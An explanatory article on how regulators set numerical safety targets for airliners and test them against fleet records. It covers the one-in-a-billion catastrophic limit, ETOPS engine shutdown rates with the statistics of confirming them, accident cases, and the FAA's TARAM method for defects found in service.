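# Verifying quantitative aviation safety targets with in-service fleet data

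## Numerical safety targets and how a fleet's record is counted

The design of a large passenger aircraft needs a type certificate before airlines may carry passengers in it. To earn one, the manufacturer must show the regulator, through tests and analysis, that the design meets a long list of requirements, some of them numerical. The strictest numerical requirement is that each kind of failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly a prototype for that long, so the case for meeting the limit rests mostly on analysis.

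Once the type enters service, airlines log the hours they fly and report failures. The hours and reported failures of all aircraft of the type make up its fleet record, which is a second kind of evidence. People in aviation safety have long asked how much of the original analysis this record can confirm. The same question arises for any system that people judge safe in advance and then watch in use. Recent examples are driverless cars and AI models.

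### Matching severity to probability

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies large aircraft in the United States under Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a closely matching code, CS-25, whose newest edition is *CS-25 Amendment 28* (2023). In both codes, paragraph 25.1309 contains the general rule for aircraft systems, which is based on failure conditions. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic pressure, that results from one or more failures. The manufacturer classifies each failure condition by the severity of its effect, and more severe conditions must be rarer. The rule describes the required rarity in words such as "remote", and separate guidance gives the numbers. The current US guidance is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), whose terms and values match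 EASA's.

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Required probability term | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | about 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | about 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | about 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |
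| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | about 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) |

"About" means that for the two rarest categories the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit. The rate is an average: the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the whole operating life of every aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft are expected to fly. The target is therefore a forecast of the fleet's record. In qualitative terms, an extremely remote condition may occur a few times in the life of the whole fleet, and an extremely improbable one is not expected to occur at all.

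The manufacturer demonstrates compliance through a system safety assessment. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that revised these requirements, defines it as a structured process for identifying the risks in a design and showing that the systems meet the safety requirements. Engineers determine what would happen if each aircraft function were lost or malfunctioned, and classify the resulting failure conditions by severity. For the serious conditions, they usually draw a fault tree, which traces each one down to the combinations of component failures that could cause it, and enter a failure rate for each component.

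In an invented example, two pumps supply a function, either one is enough, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is well inside the catastrophic limit. The analyst calculated this figure from two observable rates, and nobody has observed a rate that low.

Multiplying the two pumps' failure rates can underestimate the rate of double failures for at least two reasons. The first is common-cause failure, in which something such as contaminated fluid disables both pumps at once. If one pump failure in a hundred is of this kind, double failures happen at about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times the calculated rate. The second is that a failure may go unnoticed. Suppose the first pump can fail without anyone noticing until a check every 1,000 hours. On an average flight there is then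 a 0.5% chance that it has already failed, and the double-failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the limit.

The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* added a limit for cases where one hidden and one visible failure would together be catastrophic. In those cases, the total probability of the hidden failures may not exceed 1 in 1,000. The FAA introduced its own limit on such pairs in 2024.

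Calculated probabilities leave out some causes of accidents. The FAA does not think it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots or mechanics. For mistakes in the requirements, design and software of complex systems, it asks for a disciplined development process instead of a failure rate. A fleet's record includes accidents from all these causes.

### Where one in a billion comes from

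The figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the history appended to the FAA's guidance, the British Civil Aviation Authority started from the accident rate at the time, which it put at about one severe accident per million flight hours. It estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of those accidents. Systems on a new aircraft should therefore cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours.

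That limit applied to all catastrophic failure conditions added together, and analysing every hazard in order to prove the total turned out to be onerous and not very practical. The British authority assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Only the first of the three inputs came directly from accident statistics. The 10% was an estimate, and the hundred conditions were a working assumption. The JAA, through which European regulators cooperated before EASA existed, conceded in its guidance that the number of conditions was chosen "arbitrarily".

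The accident rate has fallen around tenfold since the 1960s. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives a five-year average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, or one per 11 to 14 million flight hours, assuming an average flight of two to two and a half hours. "Fatal" and "severe" accidents are not quite the same category, so the comparison is approximate. Repeating the calculation with the current rate would give a figure nearer 10⁻¹⁰.

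Regulators have not redone the calculation. The FAA keeps the Concorde values because, in its view, using them with fail-safe design and engineering judgement has resulted in acceptable safety in service. It adds that the values are not accident-rate goals. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that EASA plans to extend the number to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

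Under the FAA's guidance, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the rule if relevant experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. A well-documented event in service can therefore invalidate the calculation, even though no realistic amount of uneventful flying could have confirmed it.

### What a fleet record contains

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by a measure of use, and aviation commonly uses three measures. Flight hours suit equipment that works throughout the flight. Engine-hours count each running engine separately, so a twin-engine aircraft accumulates two per flight hour. A cycle is one take-off and one landing, and cycles suit parts, such as landing gear, that are used once per flight.

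The choice of unit affects the result. A fault that can arise only at touchdown, and does so once in 100 million landings, has a rate of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour on aircraft that fly one-hour routes. The rate falls to 10⁻⁹ on aircraft that fly ten-hour routes, although their landing gear is equally reliable per landing.

Regulators learn of the failures through mandatory reports. US airlines must send the FAA service difficulty reports on listed events such as in-flight fires and engine shutdowns. Manufacturers must report too, and the strictest requirements apply under ETOPS, the rules that allow twin-engine airliners to fly more than 60 minutes from an airport where they could land. Makers of ETOPS aircraft and their engines must report to the FAA every month on the worldwide fleet. Each report lists the in-flight engine shutdowns, the average shutdown rate over the last 12 months, and the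 operators, with their flight hours and cycles. The maker must also investigate any shutdown that its design may have caused.

An aircraft type approved for ETOPS at entry into service, before it has a fleet record, has a longer list of events to record for at least its first 250,000 engine-hours. The list includes fuel loss, trouble restarting an engine in flight, loss of an important power source, and some turnbacks. Most of these events harm nobody, but they are recorded because they can lead to something worse.

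A fleet's shutdown rate also depends on which events are counted. For ETOPS, EASA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Aeroplanes ETOPS Certification and Operation* (2010) counts every engine shutdown between take-off decision speed (beyond which the crew is committed to flying) and touchdown, whatever the cause, including birds and ice. Briefly cycling the start control counts as a shutdown even if the engine then runs normally to the destination. The rate excludes engines that flame out and immediately relight themselves, as well as engines that fail during taxi, though airlines still report those events.

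Worldwide accident totals show how much such choices can change a figure. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. For the same year, ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reported 85 accidents in 38 million flights, or 2.2 per million, in *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. Their flight counts are close, so the gap most likely comes from how each defines an accident.

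Both totals count flights. If flights average two to two and a half hours, the world's airlines fly roughly 75 to 100 million hours a year. This estimate could be off by a factor of two either way without affecting what follows.

Collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone compares them with the original assessment. After four crashes that killed 715 people, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how the FAA treats critical systems. Its *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006) concluded that existing practice did not ensure that certification assumptions were continuously compared with operating experience. Current guidance gives service data a modest role in this comparison. Where a system is too new for good failure data, the FAA lets the manufacturer build extra caution into the analysis and later use in-service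 results to relax it, for instance by lengthening the interval between checks.

### How many hours it takes to show a rate

Suppose a type has flown T hours and a certain failure has never happened. The true rate need not be zero, since a rare failure may simply not have come up yet. The usual tool for saying how high the rate could still be is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that occur independently and at a constant average rate. If that rate is λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure at all in T hours is

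P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

The larger λ is, the harder a clean record is to explain by luck. Statisticians commonly stop believing in luck below 5%. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is 2.996, so the 95% upper confidence bound is

λ ≤ 3/T, approximately.

If the true rate were higher than 3/T, a fleet flying T hours would have at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This percentage describes how often such a record would arise, whereas Bayesian methods combine the same hours with what engineers believed beforehand. The upper bound on the rate is 3/T with no failures, and it rises to 4.7/T with one failure, 6.3/T with two and about 17/T with ten.

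To demonstrate a failure rate directly, a fleet therefore needs failure-free hours equal to three divided by that rate. The last column below assumes a successful type with 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,500 hours a year.

| Rate to show, per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the 1,000-aircraft fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | Less than a day |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | About a month |
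| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | Nearly 9 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | About 860 years |

Even if all the world's airliners were one type, meeting the requirement in the last row would take 30 to 40 years without a single failure. The formula also assumes that the design, maintenance and use stay the same throughout, but they would change over that many years.

The example fleet flies enough hours to check a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. In six months it flies 1.75 million hours and should have about 18 such failures, which would put the true rate between roughly 0.7 and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Within a few years the estimate is precise enough to show a trend. Engine shutdowns occur at rates in this range, so regulators can set the makers of ETOPS twins limits of one to five shutdowns per 100,000 engine-hours and expect to see whether the fleet meets them.

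For a catastrophic failure condition, the same fleet's record may not reveal a large error in the assessment. The fleet flies 105 million hours over 30 years. If the assessment was wrong by a factor of ten and the true rate is 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, about one such accident is expected in that time, and there is a 35% chance that the fleet retires without one even though its design never met the target.

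Pooling the conditions makes the fleet record a little more informative. If every airliner in the world had a hundred catastrophic conditions, each exactly at its probability limit, systems alone would cause about eight to ten catastrophic accidents a year. There are now about seven fatal accidents a year from all causes, so the conditions cannot all be at their limits across the fleet. That is reassuring about the total, but it doesn't show whether any one condition on any one aircraft type has the probability the manufacturer calculated.

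Single pump failures are common enough that an analyst can measure their rate from fleet data within months. The analyst can use that rate to estimate how often both pumps fail only if the single failures are as independent, and as easy to detect, as the assessment assumed.

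## How measured engine shutdown rates justify long twin-engine flights

Regulators have made this kind of calculation most openly for engines. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but if both stop far from land it will probably crash. No fleet flies enough hours to measure how often that happens, but shutdowns of a single engine are common enough to count. Since the 1980s, the FAA and European regulators have used that count to decide how far from an airport these airliners may fly.

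The shutdown rate across the worldwide fleet of an aircraft type is used to calculate how often one engine would fail and then the other, for an unrelated reason, before the aircraft could land. A longer diversion gives the second engine more time to fail, so a type needs more reliable engines to fly farther from airports.

This approach takes far less flying than direct observation. For flights that stay within 180 minutes of an airport, EASA's target for losing both engines in this way is three per billion flight hours. A fleet would need to fly a billion hours without such an event to demonstrate that rate directly, by the 3/T formula. The FAA normally asks for 250,000 engine-hours, which a twin-engine type accumulates in 125,000 flight hours.

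### From 60 minutes to beyond 180

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces limits on twin-engine flights to 1936, when an airline flying a piston twin had to show that there were usable landing fields at least every 100 miles along its route. In 1953 the limit became 60 minutes' flying time from an airport for aircraft with two or three engines. In 1964 regulators exempted three-engine aircraft but kept the limit for twins, whose engines they did not yet consider reliable enough.

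The later extensions were exceptions to the 60-minute rule (FAA, 2007). In 1977 the FAA allowed some twins to fly up to 75 minutes from an airport over the Caribbean. In 1985, after airlines asked to fly twins from the United States to Europe, it raised the limit to 120 minutes and introduced the term ETOPS. It raised the limit to 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific, but only on flights for which the usual diversion airports were unavailable. The FAA's 2007 rule wrote these limits into regulation and allowed flights beyond 180 minutes in certain parts of the world.

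The FAA initially set no numerical limit on engine shutdowns. According to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that preceded the 2007 rule, the agency began in 1985 with a "fix all problems" approach, which required manufacturers to find and correct the cause of each engine problem in service. The guidance of December 1988 kept this approach and added a required shutdown rate. Several airlines had objected to the FAA ordering new fixes for every new problem, and the agency stopped doing so once it had a rate to monitor.

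### Qualifying on a service record

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to Part 25, sets the current requirements for manufacturers. A manufacturer may seek approval at entry into service based on tests and analysis alone, known as early ETOPS, or it may use the fleet record. It can use the record only after the worldwide fleet of that aircraft and engine combination has accumulated 250,000 engine-hours, though the FAA may accept fewer if, for example, the same engine has flown on another aircraft.

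The fleet's shutdown rate must then be low enough for the diversion time that the manufacturer wants.

| Longest diversion time | Highest IFSD rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one shutdown in |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 engine-hours |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 engine-hours |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 engine-hours |

The 0.05 limit is provisional. If a type's rate is between 0.02 and 0.05, the manufacturer must also list corrective actions that would bring the rate down to 0.02. The approval therefore depends partly on a forecast of how well those corrections will work.

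The shutdown rate is a 12-month rolling average. Every month the manufacturer adds the latest month's shutdowns and engine-hours and drops those of the same month a year earlier. The average includes every aircraft of the type, even those that never fly ETOPS routes. This gives a larger sample, although many of the hours come from shorter flights over land.

The manufacturer must also list every shutdown, every flameout and every case in which an engine did not deliver the thrust the crew wanted, with the circumstances and cause of each. Each cause needs a correction that demonstrably prevents a repeat, and the corrections go into a document that every ETOPS operator of the type must follow. ETOPS approval does not require a correction if nobody can find the cause, if a correction is technically unfeasible, or if the fleet's shutdown rate is already at or below 0.02 (0.01 for approvals beyond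 180 minutes).

EASA uses a similar method but expects fewer hours. It normally looks for 100,000 engine-hours and 12 months of service for a new engine installation, and 50,000 engine-hours for a derivative of an existing one. The reason given in its guidance is that modern engines reach a stable level of reliability by then.

An airline needs its own approval to fly an approved aircraft on long routes. Under the guidance that preceded the 2007 rule, an airline normally had to fly the type for a year before applying for 120 minutes, and then fly at 120 minutes for another year before applying for 180.

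### From a shutdown rate to one in a billion

The limits depend on how often regulators are prepared to accept the loss of both engines. EASA started from the rate of fatal accidents from all causes among modern jets, which it put at about 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, or one in 3.3 million hours. Twins on long routes should do at least as well. It then allotted a share of the total to each possible cause. Loss of all thrust through independent failures received a hundredth:

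0.3 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 100 = 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

The target for diversions of up to 180 minutes is three per billion hours. As in the Concorde calculation, the starting rate came from accident statistics and the share was a judgement. For longer diversions, EASA adopted a stricter target of one per billion hours because engines had become more reliable than assumed in the original target.

EASA's formula for the probability of losing both engines, per flight hour, is

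p = [2 × Cr × (T − t) × Mr × t] ÷ T

Here T is the length of the longest planned flight in hours, and t is the time needed to reach an airport after the first engine fails. Cr is the shutdown rate per engine-hour in cruise. Mr is the rate for an engine at maximum continuous thrust, the high setting at which the remaining engine may have to run. Based on ten years of data from engine manufacturers, EASA takes Cr to be half the overall shutdown rate and Mr to be twice that overall rate.

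EASA's example is a 20-hour flight on which one engine fails after 10 hours and the nearest usable airport is another 10 hours away. The overall shutdown rate is 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours, so Cr is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and Mr is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The steps are:

- The chance that one of the two engines fails in the first 10 hours is 2 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ × 10, or 1 in 10,000.
- The chance that the other engine then fails during the 10-hour diversion is 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10, or 1 in 5,000.
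- The chance of both is 1 in 50 million per flight. Dividing by 20 hours gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

This diversion time is the worst case for a flight of that length. A shorter diversion gives the second engine less time to fail, and a longer one leaves fewer hours in which the first failure could lead to such a diversion. The formula also assumes the longest diversion for every failure in the first part of the flight, although most routes pass closer to airports than that.

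The shutdown rate enters the formula twice. If r is the overall rate, Cr × Mr is ½r × 2r, or r², and the formula becomes

p = 2r² × t × (T − t) ÷ T

Doubling the shutdown rate therefore quadruples p. The next table applies the formula to a 20-hour flight.

| IFSD rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Diversion time | Calculated loss of both engines, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 hours | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
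| 0.02 | 2 hours | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.02 | 3 hours | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.02 | 10 hours | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.01 | 3 hours | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.01 | 10 hours | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

At a shutdown rate of 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours, the risk on a two-hour diversion is three times the target of 3 × 10⁻⁹, which helps to explain why the FAA wants a plan for reaching 0.02. At 0.02, a three-hour diversion meets the target. EASA derived its limits for diversions of up to 180 minutes from an older expression developed by ICAO, so their agreement with these results is a useful check.

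For the 2007 rule, the FAA judged the existing ETOPS record excellent and asked what could change without adding risk, instead of calculating an absolute probability. Its index multiplies the length of the route by the average distance to a diversion airport and by the square of the shutdown rate. A 5,500-mile route with diversion airports 800 nautical miles away on average, flown at a shutdown rate of 0.02, has an index of 1,760. If the rate fell to 0.01, the route could be twice as long and the airports twice as far away at the same index.

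At a rate of 0.01, a typical airliner has about two engine shutdowns in its entire life, and the FAA thought it unreasonable to expect two independent ones on the same flight. It concluded that, at this rate, independent engine failures should no longer determine how far a twin may fly. Other equipment then sets the limit, such as the cargo fire suppression system, which works only for a limited time.

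European regulators kept a sliding scale for engine shutdown rates, from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for a ten-hour diversion. EASA's formula gives both values for a 20-hour flight.

Fleet data supports the formula's failure rate for the remaining engine much less well than its other inputs, because long diversions on one engine are rare and few failures have been recorded during them. If the 1,000 aircraft of the earlier example were twins, they would have about 70 shutdowns a year at a rate of 0.01. If each shutdown led to an hour or two on one engine, the fleet would accumulate 70 to 140 single-engine hours a year, but checking a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ takes at least 150,000 hours. EASA describes the doubled rate for the remaining engine as an estimate from an analysis of engine fleets. If the true factor were four, p would double.

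### How precisely a fleet measures the rate

A type with 250,000 engine-hours and a measured rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours has had five shutdowns. At 95% confidence, that count is consistent with true rates from about 0.007 to 0.047 per 1,000 engine-hours. Because p depends on the square of the rate, this sevenfold range becomes a fiftyfold range in the calculated probability of losing both engines.

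Some types that don't deserve approval will therefore pass the numerical test. Suppose a type's true rate is 0.03 per 1,000 engine-hours, 50% above the limit for 180 minutes. In 250,000 engine-hours it should have seven or eight shutdowns, but it has a 24% chance of having five or fewer. At a true rate of 0.04 the chance is still 7%. The test can also fail types that meet the limit, since one whose true rate is exactly 0.02 would fail 38% of the time.

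Verifying the limit for flights beyond 180 minutes requires a longer service record. Over 250,000 engine-hours, a type can have no more than two shutdowns and still meet the limit of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. A type whose true shutdown rate is twice the limit has a 12% chance of meeting it over those hours, and p calculated from its true rate would be four times the value at the limit.

The estimate improves quickly as the fleet grows. The example fleet of 1,000 twins flies 7 million engine-hours a year. If it has 70 shutdowns in a year, the true rate is between about 0.008 and 0.013 per 1,000 engine-hours, and p is known to within a factor of two, provided the rest of the formula is right. EASA calls an engine family mature only after 500,000 hours of operation in a wide range of climates, and only if every approved model has met its reliability objective steadily for at least two years.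 Until then, a board of specialists meets periodically to review the data.

Collecting more flight hours does not correct for events that the shutdown rate leaves out. Both regulators' definitions of a shutdown exclude cases where an engine keeps running but does not deliver the thrust the crew asks for. Some commenters have argued that these cases should count because such an engine is useless for the rest of the flight, but the FAA declined because it had never counted them. The commenters have a point when the rate is used to calculate the risk of losing all thrust.

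The shutdown rate is also slightly lower than it would be per hour of flight, because its denominator includes time engines spend running on the ground. Boeing suggested counting only engine-hours in flight, but the FAA kept total engine-hours because airlines already tracked them.

### Why a high rate does not end an approval

An airline has far fewer aircraft than the world fleet, so its shutdown rate varies much more. The FAA gives the example of an airline with ten twins, each flying ten hours a day, which together accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year. One shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is above the limit of 0.01, and the shutdown stays in the rolling average for 12 months. An airline with 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns in the same period and still be under the limit.

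A ten-aircraft fleet with a true rate of 0.01, exactly at the limit, averages 0.73 shutdowns a year. One shutdown is enough to put it over the limit for the year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.73), or 52%. A large fleet with the same true rate also exceeds the limit nearly half the time. Small and large fleets differ more when the engines are better than required. At a true rate of 0.005, half the limit, the ten-aircraft airline still has a 31% chance of exceeding 0.01 in a given year, compared with about 3% for the 100-aircraft airline.

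Airlines and manufacturers feared that regulators would withdraw approvals over high shutdown rates. The FAA answered that it would not revoke an airline's approval on that basis alone. A high rate may be due to chance or to a design fault that affects every operator of the type, which penalising one airline would not correct. The airline must investigate each shutdown and report what it is doing to prevent another. If more shutdowns follow, the FAA looks at whether the corrections are working, bearing in mind that a small fleet may need a year to get back under the limit. It may shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval if it finds a common cause or a systemic problem in how the airline runs its ETOPS flights.

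The limits that trigger a review of an airline's whole ETOPS programme are also slightly higher than those for the world fleet. This reduces false alarms, but small operators with real problems will take longer to reach them.

EASA treats the world-fleet rate with similar caution. Exceeding the target may not change an approval, particularly early on, when a single shutdown can produce a high rate. A single serious event can lead to corrective action even when the rate is within the target. Engineers at both agencies therefore consider the causes of shutdowns when they interpret the rate.

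Regulators can act on a world-fleet shutdown rate alone. General Electric objected to this power during the 2007 rulemaking, citing guidance that rates below a certain level were not unsafe. The FAA replied that several causes, each tolerable on its own, might together produce an unacceptable rate. In that case it could issue an airworthiness directive requiring several corrections at once.

### Failures that stop both engines

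EASA's formula, like the calculation for the two pumps, holds only for independent failures. Most propulsion accidents have other origins. The EASA guidance that contains the formula lists engines that burst and throw debris, common causes, and engine failures that crews or mechanics made worse. The FAA considers common causes, cascading failures and running out of fuel the greatest threat to long flights.

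In two of the best-known cases, both engines stopped because the aircraft had run out of fuel. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 took off with too little fuel and glided to a landing at Gimli in Canada. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 leaked fuel over the Atlantic without the crew realising, and it glided to the Azores. Everyone on board could have died, and the FAA called both outcomes extremely lucky.

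In January 2008, British Airways flight 38, a Boeing 777 from Beijing, lost thrust on both engines while approaching Heathrow. It landed short of the runway, and nobody died. British investigators concluded that ice from the fuel system had most likely restricted the fuel flow to each engine. Both engines were still running at reduced thrust, so the event would not have counted toward the type's shutdown rate.

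The latest case, still under investigation, is Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed just after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026), the preliminary report found that both engines' fuel switches had moved to the cutoff position, one second apart, about three seconds after lift-off. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other denies doing so. Within 14 seconds the crew had moved both switches back and the engines had begun to restart, but the aircraft was too low to recover.

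The preliminary report did not determine whether a person, a mechanical fault or an electronic fault moved the switches. In 2018 the FAA had warned that some Boeing 737s had switches with the locking feature disengaged, and it recommended inspections but did not require them. Analysis of the engines was still under way in June 2026, according to Ryan's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Air-India Flight Crash* (2026) reports that an Indian minister told parliament on 29 July that the manufacturer had examined the switches, including their locks, and found no abnormality. Inspection of the complete thrust control module was continuing. Whatever the cause, both engines lost fuel within a second of each other, and two independent failures would almost never occur so close together.

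Even a few shutdowns with shared causes can make the calculated figure irrelevant. At 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a twin has a shutdown about once in 50,000 flight hours. If one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, twins would lose both engines twice in 100 million flight hours, twenty times the rate in EASA's example. To stay below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, fewer than one shutdown in 20,000 can have a shared cause. Showing this from the record would take about 60,000 shutdowns without a double loss. At the same shutdown rate, a fleet would need 3 billion flight hours to have that many. Demonstrating 10⁻⁹ directly would take the same number of hours, so counting single shutdowns does not reduce the flying needed to verify this part of the risk.

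Regulators have two replies. The first is that shared causes also threaten aircraft with more engines. An Eastern Airlines L-1011 nearly lost all three engines after mechanics installed a part incorrectly on each of them, and volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747. An aircraft that runs out of fuel loses all its engines. If ETOPS is meant to let twins fly the routes of larger aircraft without much change in risk, what matters is the protection an extra engine or two would add, which is mainly against independent failures.

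The FAA's working group calculated the engine shutdown rates at which three- and four-engine aircraft would have the same risk as a twin with 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. It treated the loss of three engines as critical on both, and found rates of 0.2 for a three-engine aircraft and 0.1 for a four-engine aircraft. Actual engines shut down far less often than either rate. The shutdown record is good evidence for this comparison between aircraft, but much weaker evidence that a twin will lose all thrust less than once in a billion hours.

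The other reply is a set of precautions that the FAA calls "preclude and protect". Airlines and manufacturers try to prevent anything that would force a diversion, and make sure the aircraft can complete one safely. The FAA does not want one person to service both engines at the same time, because that person could make the same mistake on both and cause both to fail. Airlines monitor the condition of each engine and its oil consumption, and manufacturers must design engines to withstand heavy rain and hail.

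Protection means keeping the flight safe after something has gone wrong. The aircraft needs at least three independent sources of electrical power. Its cargo fire suppression must last for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes, since a fire breaks out in a cargo hold about once in 10 million flight hours. The crew must also have enough fuel for a diversion at low altitude after a loss of cabin pressure. Boeing found that a modern four-engine aircraft with normal reserves on a 16-hour route could not reach its origin or destination at 10,000 feet if it lost pressure between roughly 7 and 12½ hours into the flight.

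The two fuel cases led to a requirement that new designs warn the crew when the remaining fuel falls below what the flight to the destination needs, while there is still enough to divert. For approvals of up to 180 minutes, the 2007 rule exempted twins that already had type certificates, including the 767 and the A330.

These measures are sensible, but they produce no number to compare with 10⁻⁹. They also work best against causes that engineers already know about, and the FAA describes its safety enhancements as methods of preventing threats from known sources. The British Airways Flight 38 accident happened a year after the final rule and resulted from a form of fuel icing that engineers had not anticipated.

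### What happened to shutdown rates

Before ETOPS began, the FAA considered 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours the best the industry could achieve. By 2007, rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower. Under the formula, that drop alone cuts the calculated risk of both engines failing independently to a quarter. ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004.

The FAA attributes the improvement to better designs and to the maintenance programmes that manufacturers and airlines used to keep their fleets within the ETOPS limits. That is plausible, because the limits gave manufacturers a commercial reason to find the cause of every shutdown. But engines would probably have improved in those two decades anyway, and there was no comparable group of engines unaffected by ETOPS, since even engines on three- and four-engine aircraft benefited from changes made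 for twins.

Published shutdown rates for individual engine types are scarce, although manufacturers send them to the FAA every month. *Safe With Three* (Lacagnina, 2006) gives one older figure in its account of a four-engine Boeing 747 that flew on from Los Angeles to Britain after its crew shut down an engine. In the 12 months before that February 2005 flight, the RB211-524 engine had 0.0073 shutdowns per 1,000 engine flight hours, or about one every 137,000 hours. Airlines also used this engine on the twin-engine 767.

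The incident also shows how slowly a correction can reach a fleet. A worn joint in the engine's compressor casing had caused two earlier shutdowns, and Rolls-Royce had already issued instructions for modifying it when an engine was taken apart for overhaul. This engine had run for 24,539 hours without being taken apart, so it still had the old joint. A separate software change, meant to prevent overheating during such failures, had reached 80% of the airline's affected engines but not this one. When regulators give credit for corrective actions, the forecast shutdown rate applies only to engines that have received them.

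### The A320neo restriction of 2018

An aircraft can also lose its approval because of its fleet's record. In mid-2017 Pratt & Whitney changed a seal in the high-pressure compressor of its PW1100G engine to make it more durable. The engine powers some of Airbus's A320neo family of short- and medium-range twins. According to AIN (2018), an aviation news service, engines with the new seal entered service that December. By mid-February they had been involved in four incidents, all in-flight shutdowns or rejected take-offs.

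On 9 February 2018 EASA (2018) issued an emergency airworthiness directive warning that an engine problem could shut down both engines on one aircraft. EASA had not yet established the root cause, but preliminary findings pointed to engines built from a particular serial number onwards. The trade magazine ATW reported 43 affected engines in a fleet of 113 aircraft. AeroInside's *EASA issues EAD regarding A320 Neo and A321 Neo engines* (2018) reports that EASA withdrew ETOPS with immediate effect. Aircraft with two affected engines could make only three more flights, while those with one could continue on ordinary routes.

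EASA had little data. If all 43 engines had flown ten hours a day since 1 December, they would have accumulated about 30,000 engine-hours, and most had probably flown much less. If two of the four incidents were shutdowns, the rate for these engines was at least about 0.07 per 1,000 engine-hours, more than three times the limit for 180-minute flights, but an estimate from two events is very uncertain. The type's 12-month average would have been lower because it included hours from engines with the old seal.

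EASA acted without waiting for the average shutdown rate to change, because engineers had found a feature common to the failing engines. The formula requires the two engines to fail independently, and this no longer held for an aircraft with one such engine on each wing. In March EASA (2018) revised the directive, after the manufacturer had issued service bulletins for the affected engines.

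## How regulators use in-service failures to decide when to act

When EASA restricted the A320neo in 2018, it had to decide which aircraft could keep flying, and for how long. It did not try to work out whether the engine had met its certification target. Most regulatory work on aircraft in service is similar. Continued airworthiness means keeping a certified type safe by correcting what fails. Engineers who work on it use the fleet record to find defects and set deadlines for fixing them, and they can do this without confirming that a catastrophic failure condition is as rare as the manufacturer calculated.

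In the draft revision of its *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, the FAA tells its engineers not to use the method to validate or invalidate an earlier certification. TARAM is for estimating how many people a known defect is likely to kill before someone fixes it. This is easier than checking a certification, because engineers can measure the failure rate of a defect that has already caused failures.

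The first TARAM handbook appeared in 2011. According to the draft of its accompanying policy statement, the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, the agency previously had a formal method only for engines. Otherwise, its engineers relied on judgement and, very loosely, on the certification guidance.

### From a reported failure to expected deaths

FAA engineers screen the reports that airlines and manufacturers send in. According to the US National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), an engineer first makes a quick qualitative assessment. If the problem looks urgent, the FAA acts before doing the calculations. Otherwise the engineer does a TARAM analysis and presents it to a review board, which decides whether to issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to airlines. An emergency directive takes effect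 immediately, while an ordinary one follows a period of public comment. Only the head of the FAA can ground an aircraft type.

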